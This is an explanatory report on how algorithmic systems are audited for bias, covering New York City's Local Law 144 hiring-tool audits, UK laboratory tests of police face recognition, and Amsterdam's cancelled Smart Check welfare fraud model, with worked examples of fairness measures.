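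People usually judge these ratios by the *four-fifths rule*. Under this rule, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US federal law on workplace discrimination, generally treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the table, only Black women have a ratio below 0.8. But *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) points out that the EEOC itself calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Whether a ratio is above or below 0.8 does not by itself establish whether there was unlawful discrimination.

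Local Law 144 doesn't mention the four-fifths rule or set any other minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.30 has complied with it, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

Ratios for small categories are unstable. In one example in DCWP's rule, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do, but the summary must still give the number of people in the category and their selection rate.

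Some tools only give each applicant a score. For these, the auditor calculates each category's *scoring rate*, the share of its applicants who score above the median of all applicants, and divides it by the highest category's scoring rate. The result, called the impact ratio, can be very misleading if the employer is interested only in the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the top twenty applicants are sixteen men and four women, and the employer interviews only those twenty, a woman has a quarter of a man's chance of an interview. Gerchick and colleagues say that one of the main faults of the published audits is that their measures don't reflect how employers use the tools.

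### What the ratio leaves out

Given enough applicants, a tool that picked people at random would be useless for hiring but would have impact ratios close to 1.00 for every category, because the calculation takes no account of who can do the job. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that under US civil rights law, any screening device is evaluated on whether it measures what the job requires. An auditor can complete a Local Law 144 audit without checking this.

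The ratio also does not measure errors within each group. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified, and the tool advances 50 people from each group. In group A it picks 45 qualified people and 5 unqualified ones, but in group B it picks 25 of each. The impact ratio is 1.00 because the selection rates are equal, yet the tool rejects 10% of the qualified people in group A and 50% of those in group B.

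A low impact ratio can also be misleading. In the earlier example, the CV tool advanced 42% of one group and 18% of another, a ratio of 0.43. Even a perfect tool would have had a ratio of 0.50, because a smaller share of the second group was qualified. Equal selection rates and equal error rates are different standards of fairness, and a tool often can't meet both.

The audit does not cover age or disability, even though the EEOC's first settlement over automated hiring, in 2023, concerned software that rejected older applicants. According to Gerchick and colleagues, Groves and colleagues studied the public comments on the city's draft rules and found that industry lobbying had helped shape both the definition of the tools and the short list of protected characteristics.

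Pooling data can also hide a disparity at one employer. Employers that use the same tool can share an audit if each has contributed its own records, and an employer new to the tool can rely entirely on other companies' records. The pooled records don't have to come from similar jobs. Suppose one employer's tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.60. The other employers in the pool advance 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The audit then reports rates of 50% and 48%, and every employer in the pool can publish a ratio of 0.96.

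If there are too few records for a meaningful calculation, the auditor can use test data instead, such as made-up CVs. DCWP set no requirements for the quality of these data, though the summary must explain where they came from.

Many applicants don't state their sex or race. DCWP forbids auditors to guess, which avoids the problem the British regulator found in recruitment tools but leaves these applicants out of the calculation. In the table above, suppose another 100 women had not stated their sex and the tool had advanced 20 of them. The true selection rate for women would be 37.5%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.85 to 0.78. Gerchick and colleagues examined all 116 audits they could find from the law's first sixteen months and concluded that, after allowing for missing data, the tools could often breach the four-fifths rule.

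### How many employers publish an audit

Wright and colleagues tested the law from an applicant's point of view. In October and November 2023, they had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices from 391 employers. The employers were a random sample from a list made up largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking at its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to employers to ask what they had missed.

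The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers emailed to applicants. The search also covered mostly professional jobs.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without an audit might not use such a tool, might give it too little weight for the law to apply, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many the law covers. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

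Surprisingly few of the impact ratios in the published audits, nine of 386, were below 0.8. The tools may treat groups similarly, but Wright and colleagues report that auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues (2024) said that, in their experience, many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in the city.

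This evidence is anecdotal, and auditors benefit commercially when people believe hiring tools need auditing. But employers have a reason to hide bad results. A ratio of 0.70 on a company's website is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue it. The researchers calculate that a year of daily fines under Local Law 144 comes to at most $547,500, and a federal discrimination case can cost much more.

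Even the employers that publish their audits don't make the results easy to use. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding audits because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the previous year's figures. An applicant who found an audit would usually see tables of ratios with little explanation.

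### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

DCWP has relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. In testimony on another bill, it told the City Council that it had not received many complaints about the law and was taking an "education-first approach".

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test complaints about hiring tools by calling 311, the city's hotline. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of these calls were misrouted and never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI, advises employers on bias audits, recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that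 had allegedly broken the law. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted their results. DCWP had a formal workbook for such reviews and could ask the city's technology office for help, but it used neither. All 32 companies came from lists of published audits that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, so neither review covered employers that had published no audit.

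DCWP replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it waits for complaints and receives hardly any, so it would not see widespread non-compliance even if it existed. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to fix the handling of complaints, consult the technology office, check that companies renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

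WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes a tougher approach at DCWP under Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The mayor has also given the agency more money and staff, and it has a new division for research and data analysis. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, a newspaper report from October 2026, reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

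WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, but most of the initiatives it highlights concern prices, subscriptions and customer service. DCWP now has more capacity to check hiring tools than it had during the Comptroller's review, but it is unclear whether the agency will use much of that capacity to enforce Local Law 144.

### Whether a narrow audit is better than none

Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that they struggled to get the data they needed, and that the law's vagueness lets dishonest firms choose favourable figures. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) note that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), the founder and lead data scientist of the auditing company Eticas.ai, describe the required tests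 as a minimum in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They built software to automate these tests, and list the choice of demographic groups, the impact ratio and the reliability of the data among the areas that need attention.

Still, there is a reasonable case for the law. Before it took effect, applicants had almost no public figures on how hiring tools treated different groups. Every audit now uses the same formulas, so researchers can combine the results in one dataset, as Gerchick and colleagues did. They could not do this with the EU's internal assessments, because providers don't have to publish their technical documentation. Wright and colleagues, though critical of the law, think its main benefit may come from making employers stop, measure the results and discuss whether they need the tool. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools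 for jobs in New York City. That might not reduce discrimination, since human recruiters can also be biased and nobody has to publish impact ratios for their decisions.

People may mistake a narrow audit result for a general one. When the law took effect, some news outlets reported that companies would have to prove their software was free of racial and gender bias. An employer with a pooled ratio of 0.96 can easily encourage that belief. The law itself does nothing about a bad ratio, so it depends on pressure from elsewhere. Burrows writes that the Trump administration is attacking the federal protection against practices that put some groups at an unjustified disadvantage. If that protection weakens, employers will have less to fear from publishing a bad ratio but also less reason to improve it.

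Some of the faults would be fairly easy to fix. Wright and colleagues suggest covering every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give it, so that an employer could no longer escape the law by describing its hiring process differently. They also suggest requiring all audits to be submitted to a central collection in a standard format.

They also suggest setting a minimum impact ratio, even if it is arbitrary. This would give the audit a pass mark, like those in crash tests, and would stop the use of tools with the most unequal results. But a vendor could reach the minimum by adjusting scores until the selection rates matched, without making the tool better at recognising good applicants. A minimum would work better alongside a test of whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

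Other states have not copied New York City's audit requirement. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on the city's but requires employers to give notice instead of commissioning bias audits. Courts there may consider evidence of bias testing in discrimination suits, so employers will have some reason to test their tools voluntarily. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and has required them to tell employees when they use AI. Illinois bans the discrimination that New York City's law only requires employers to measure, but it doesn't require them to publish figures that would help applicants detect it.

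## Laboratory tests of police face recognition in the United Kingdom

Face recognition is easier to test than hiring software because a laboratory can recruit people, record who they are, and check whether each reported match is correct. New York's auditors don't know which rejected applicants could have done the job. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, has tested several face recognition systems bought for the police. It follows a fixed procedure and publishes error rates by sex, ethnicity and age. This is about as close as AI testing comes to a crash test, except that there is no pass mark, and the police were already using two of the systems when the laboratory tested them.

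### How a face search works

The software finds a face in a picture and converts it into a *template*, a list of numbers that should be similar for two pictures of the same person. It compares this template with those of faces on file and gives each pair a *similarity score*. If the score is above a chosen *threshold*, the software reports a possible match.

In *live* face recognition, software compares the faces of people passing street cameras with a *watchlist*, a set of pictures of people the police want to find. If it finds a match, it alerts officers nearby. In *retrospective* face recognition, an investigator submits a picture, for example from a doorbell camera, and the software lists the most similar faces in a database.

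Two rates describe how well a live system works:

$$\text{true positive identification rate}=\frac{\text{passes by people on the watchlist that the software identifies correctly}}{\text{all passes by people on the watchlist}}$$

$$\text{false positive identification rate}=\frac{\text{passes by people not on the watchlist that cause an alert}}{\text{all passes by people not on the watchlist}}$$

For retrospective searches, the same rates are calculated per search instead of per pass. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so the police get fewer false alerts but miss more of the people they are looking for. A longer watchlist produces more false alerts, because the software compares each passer-by with every face on it. As long as false alerts remain rare, a list ten times as long produces about ten times as many.

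### Earlier tests by sex and skin colour

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while no program misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Classifying someone's sex is a different task from identifying them, so these figures don't apply to a police search. But the study made it much more common to report results for combined groups, such as darker-skinned women.

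The US standards agency NIST has tested face recognition since 2000. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on pictures they have not seen. In 2019, it published results by demographic group for 189 algorithms, using about 18 million pictures. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. They tended to be highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and higher for women than for men. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training pictures matter. Some of the most accurate search algorithms had no measurable differences between groups. NIST's more recent results show the accuracy gaps between vendors narrowing, according to *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026). Vendors now compete on large databases and faces in profile. However,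 vendors can have similar overall accuracy while their error rates still differ widely between demographic groups.

British police also had a legal reason to test. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

### The 2023 test of live face recognition

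The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police both used NeoFace, software made by NEC. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the laboratory's test of it. The 405 participants were extras from acting agencies and volunteer police cadets, aged 12 to 76. In July and August 2022, they mixed with the crowds at five real police deployments in London and Cardiff. They walked past the cameras about 4,000 times, and staff logged each pass by scanning a barcode on the participant's badge. The laboratory later replayed the video through the software.

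The test watchlist contained about 178,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. Real watchlists had fewer than 10,000. The longer list produced enough false alerts to compare groups, and Mansfield then scaled the results down to match a watchlist of realistic length. Balancing the list by sex and ethnicity avoided the mistake of crash tests that used only a dummy the size of an average man.

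At NEC's default threshold of 0.6, the software recognised participants on 89% of their passes. With a watchlist of 10,000, the estimated false positive rate was 0.017%, or about 1 in 6,000. An earlier version had recognised about 72% and falsely flagged about 1 in 1,000.

Some of this performance came from adjustments made after the event. The laboratory first got 85%, then relaxed the rules on which faces the software should process, which raised the figure to 89% and slightly increased false alerts. In Cardiff, the cameras failed in 33°C heat, and the police set up a replacement without the usual checks. It recognised far fewer people until the laboratory changed the settings for the replay, a correction that officers on the street that afternoon did not have.

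The true positive rate at 0.6 was 91% for Asian participants, 89% for White participants and 86% for Black participants. For Black women it was 83%, compared with 90% for everyone else. Mansfield called these results "equitable" because none of the differences was statistically significant at the 5% level. The gap between Black women and everyone else was very close to significant, with a *p*-value of 0.051, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 5% of the time. The test included only 60 Black women, so it could easily have failed to detect a real difference.

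The clearest differences were in false positives, and they depended on the threshold. At 0.56, the software falsely matched 33 participants, of whom 22 were Black, 8 Asian and 3 White, although White participants made nearly half the passes. At 0.6, it falsely matched seven people, none of them White, but Mansfield found no significant imbalance among so few. At 0.64, there were no false matches. He recommended a threshold of 0.6 or higher.

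This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than 4,000 independent passes would provide, because the same faces passed the cameras about ten times each and false matches cluster on particular people. Both false alerts at 0.62 came from one participant. A different group of 405 people might have included several people prone to false matches, or none.

### From one pass to a crowd

Even a rate of 1 in 6,000 matters when about 38,000 people walk towards the cameras in a day, as they did in Oxford Street on the busiest day of the test. The table assumes that 20 of them, an invented number, were on a watchlist of 10,000. It uses the rates that Mansfield measured at the original, stricter face-detection settings, which is why the figure at 0.6 is 85%.

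| Threshold | True positive rate | Wanted people found | Wanted people missed | False positive rate | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 16 | 4 | under 0.004% | under 2 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 17 | 3 | 0.014% | 5 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 18 | 2 | 0.027% | 10 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 19 | 1 | 0.065% | 25 |

If the police lower the threshold from 0.60 to 0.56, they find two more wanted people and stop about twenty more innocent ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who is on the list. The police might accept it for a suspected murderer but not for someone who missed a court date.

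The share of alerts that are right also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. At 0.60, about three in four alerts in this example are right. If only two wanted people had walked past, the software would be just as accurate and there would still be five false alerts, but about three in four alerts would be wrong.

POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that the Metropolitan Police's false positive rate in 2024–25 was 0.0003% at a threshold of 0.6. That is less than a fiftieth of the laboratory's estimate. Of the 2,077 alerts, 2,067 were correct, and the alerts led to 962 arrests. Shorter watchlists, better-placed cameras, newer software or a different way of counting faces could explain some of the difference from the laboratory's estimate. The police cannot tell from these records how many wanted people walked past without an alert, which the laboratory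 could measure only because it knew who its participants were.

### The algorithm behind the Police National Database

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and UK forces make around 25,000 face searches of it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Face search was added in 2013 and upgraded in 2021, and it uses software from the company Cognitec. The Home Office did not commission this test of face search until winter 2023, and published the results in December 2025.

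The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which reused pictures of 401 of the earlier participants and a database of about 180,000 faces. When the person was in the database, Cognitec's software put the right picture first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. In the 2023 test, NEC's retrospective searches were judged equitable on this measure alone. By that standard, Cognitec's software would have looked almost perfect for every group.

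This time the laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, so that any match above the threshold was false, and the results were very different.

| Group | Right person found, threshold 0.9 | False match, threshold 0.8 | False match, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 96.9% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
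| Black men | 83.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 92.1% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Everyone | 91.9% | 2.7% | 32.6% |

At a match threshold of 0.8, 9.9% of searches for Black women returned a false match, compared with 0.1% for White women. The figure for Black women is based on only 60 women, so it could be off by several percentage points, but not by enough to close the gap. At a threshold of 0.9, there were no false matches, but the software missed 17% of Black men who were in the database.

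In its account, the Home Office does not give the threshold that police use, but it reports that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at that setting. In the laboratory's tests, the software exceeded 99% only at thresholds below 0.8, where false matches were common. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, so each search has many more chances of a false match.

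In a retrospective search, the person at risk is someone in the database who resembles the person in the picture and may become a suspect. Most false candidates come from the same group as the person in the picture, so the risk to each group also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated who would appear as the top false candidate, at a threshold of 0.7, if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. White men account for about 69% of the arrests in the data but would make up 29% of the top false candidates. Black women account for only 1% of the arrests but would make up 9% of the top false candidates.

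### The Home Office's response and the replacement

The Home Office acknowledged that the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances". It pointed out that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check any match, and that police must treat a match as intelligence, not evidence. Police leaders reissued the training and guidance. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to investigate, and announced that it had bought a new algorithm.

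The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told it about the facial recognition tool's bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The APCC (2025), which represents England and Wales's elected police and crime commissioners, complained that police had been using the tool without adequate safeguards. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces successfully pressed to keep a biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects, which is the same trade-off shown in the tables.

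The database was also running old software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the police had version 5.5 when 5.9 was current. Cognitec told the publication that its upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. The laboratory tested only one version, so its figures neither support nor contradict this claim.

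The replacement comes from the company Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), it was tested on the same pictures. At every threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 (Idemia uses a different scale), it found the right person in every search and returned no false matches, so there were no differences between groups. Differences reappeared outside that range. At a threshold of 7,727, for example, it found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women.

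The Home Office planned an operational test for early 2026. In November, it announced in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces could start using the new algorithm in 2027, and called it "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The announcement gives no error rates from 2026. The published results show only that the algorithm made no errors on good pictures of 401 people at well-chosen thresholds. The laboratory found the safe range of thresholds using those same pictures, and the range could narrow or disappear with blurred pictures or a database of 19 million.

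Still, Idemia clearly did better than Cognitec on the same test, and direct comparisons like this are rare in AI auditing. In March 2026, the National Physical Laboratory (2026) used the dataset again to test a live system, Corsight's Apollo 4. But once several products score close to 100%, a test can no longer distinguish between them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the US responded to a similar problem by introducing a harder crash test, and the laboratory could make its own test harder by using lower-quality images.

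### On the street and in the police station

The laboratory's photographers usually took a second picture if the first was out of focus or the person's eyes were shut, but investigators have to use whatever image is available. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 3,813 searches of the Police National Database by Police Scotland, of which 57 (1.5%) produced a match or lead. The same system put the right person first in nearly every laboratory search. Many of the people in Police Scotland's pictures were probably not in the database, and other pictures may have been too blurred to match.

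Mansfield also left officers' decisions out of the test, although the Home Office relies on them as its main safeguard. Researchers who gave evidence to the UK Parliament stressed that people make the final identification by choosing from the software's list. When White and colleagues (2015) tested passport officers with such lists, the officers did no better than students, who made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Specialist examiners did better by about 20 percentage points. An error rate for the software alone could therefore overstate the errors made in practice if officers reject most false matches, or understate them if officers pick the wrong face from a list that contains the right one.

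According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, HMICFRS reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, and some did too little to corroborate matches. In a few cases, officers relied on matches too heavily and acted inappropriately. Inspectors also found that users had submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. The reissued guidance had evidently not reached everyone.

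An accurate system can also be of little use. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that railway police in London spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, which produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. In Croydon, the Home Office credits a six-month pilot with 173 arrests. The difference may be due more to the watchlists and locations than to the software.

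A face recognition system can be unfair if it correctly identifies people from one group more often than others. Essex Police paused its live system in 2026 after a study found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people correctly than people of other ethnicities, according to Sky News' *Facial recognition to be 'rolled out' across UK* (2026). A wanted Black person was therefore more likely to be caught than a wanted White person. The force said in March that an update had fixed the problem.

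Courts can use measurements like these, but accuracy alone can't settle whether the police should scan crowds at all. A human rights challenge to live face recognition failed in 2026, and the government plans a law that would allow its use only when officers believe that wanted people could be in the area. The plans would also require independent testing for bias and create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) objects to live face recognition as "suspicionless mass surveillance" that subjects innocent people to identity checks. Greater accuracy would mean fewer people were stopped by mistake, but the cameras would still scan everyone who walked past.

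## Amsterdam's test of a model for finding welfare fraud

In 2023, Amsterdam tried out Smart Check, a model that picked welfare applications for investigation, and then cancelled it. The model had passed the city's tests on past applications but did worse on new ones. Outsiders rarely see such a case in detail. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there have been comparatively few independent evaluations of AI systems in use by public bodies.

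Much of the public evidence comes from a joint investigation by the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists its code and documents. Data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran tests the journalists had written and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' methodology, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, acknowledges that this arrangement required some trust in the city, and that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

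### What the model was meant to replace

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can send it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The applicant may have to wait longer for money. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

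Smart Check was supposed to choose whom to investigate in place of the caseworker. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find a real problem more often. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection. People who receive too much have to pay it back, which can put them in debt. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes keeping people out of debt as the main aim.

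The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. For each new application, it calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

The model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", which covers honest mistakes as well as fraud. City staff had assigned this label in the past cases used for training, and the city admitted that it was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had wrongly suspected one group more often, the model could learn to do the same. More than half of the training cases had the label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

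### The safeguards

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm that created risk profiles. It resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The city chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see what raised a score. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as obvious stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights, and got approval from its data protection officer, the city's personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte.

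During the pilot, a person still had to review every flag. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025) describes a checklist of six questions that staff used to decide whether a flagged application needed a specialist. A different employee made the final decision on the benefit. The application form disclosed the algorithm and let applicants opt out, but none did.

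In late 2021, the city consulted its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, about the model. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing every applicant's personal data was disproportionate. At that rate, the pilot's 1,582 applications would have included about 47 fraudulent ones. In response, the city removed age and some other variables from the model but continued the project.

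### Choosing a measure of fairness

To test for bias, the city had to decide which kind of unequal treatment mattered most. The table gives Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Meaning | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged applicants, out of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged applicants, out of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
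| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged applicants, out of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged applicants, out of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

*Statistical parity* requires the same share of each group to be flagged, much like an impact ratio of 1.00 in New York. The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by this measure and the two below it, but against Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, because flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong.

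Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because officials wanted each group to carry the same burden of needless investigations. They thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency. The false positive share was also easier to calculate, because the city had to check only the flagged applications, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged applications were in order.

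### Why the measures conflict

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply. In group A, 400 applications contain a real problem, and in group B, 200 do. These shares, 40% and 20%, are the groups' *base rates*. The model finds three-quarters of the problems in each group. The last two columns show two possible versions of the model for group B. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Group A | Group B, same false positive share as A | Group B, same false discovery rate as A |
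|---|---|---|---|
| Real problems | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Share flagged | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| False positive share | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| False positive rate | 16.7% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| False discovery rate | 25% | 40% | 25% |

If the city wrongly flags 100 people in each group, a flag is much less reliable in group B. If it instead makes flags equally reliable in both groups, it wrongly flags twice as many people in group A as in group B. The false positive rate differs between the groups in both cases.

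The general relationship is

$$\text{false positive rate}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{d}{1-d}\times r$$

where *p* is the base rate, *d* is the false discovery rate and *r* is the share of real problems that the model finds. For group A, this gives (0.4/0.6) × (0.25/0.75) × 0.75, or 16.7%. If *d* and *r* are the same for two groups but *p* is different, their false positive rates must differ too, unless the model makes no false accusations or finds nothing at all.

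Lighthouse Reports goes slightly too far in writing that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. The city could flag 150 people correctly and 50 wrongly in each group, which would make the share flagged, the false positive share and the false discovery rate all equal. But the model would find only 37.5% of the problems in group A and 75% in group B, so someone with a faulty application would be twice as likely to be caught in group B.

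This result came from a dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would commit another crime. ProPublica studied defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that among those who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that the ratings were about equally reliable for both groups, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants rated higher risk did reoffend. Both sets of figures were correct, and researchers then proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can equalise all of these error rates at once.

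The base rates may be wrong. The figures for Amsterdam's first model imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data needed investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants, but some of that difference could reflect how staff judged the two groups.

### Tests on past applications

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants. The false positive share was about 30% higher for people without Dutch citizenship than for Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as high for people with a non-Western nationality as for those with a Western one. It was 14% higher for men than for women.

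The city checked its caseworkers in the same way, which organisations rarely do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

The developers tried to correct the model by *reweighting* its training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. Among cases that had needed investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and they did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened the link in the data between having a non-Western nationality and needing investigation. Nationality was not an input to the model, but the model could have learned that link through other characteristics.

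Reweighting almost eliminated the difference in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the city's existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry still contains that claim, although it lists the model as out of use.

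But the gap in the false discovery rate had grown. The city had not checked the gap in the false positive rate between full-time parents and people without children, which had also grown. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants overall could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular neighbourhoods.

### The live pilot

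The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023. According to Çapkurt, the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26%. This time, a flag could lead to a real investigation.

Bias reappeared, but in the opposite direction from the first version. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged.

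The journalists concluded that the model led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low, since such applications were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

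The city's account of the pilot is more favourable. Çapkurt, citing a letter from the alderman responsible, writes that the model selected applications more effectively than the manual process. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, also reports that false positives fell. This disagreement is difficult to settle because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker decisions on the same applications to compare with the model's.

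The pilot was also small for measuring bias. Suppose half of the applicants were women and half of the 408 flags were wrong. A 22% difference would then mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. If the model treated both sexes equally, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. On these assumptions, the reversal could be partly noise. Staff decided which flags were wrong, so their judgement may also have contributed.

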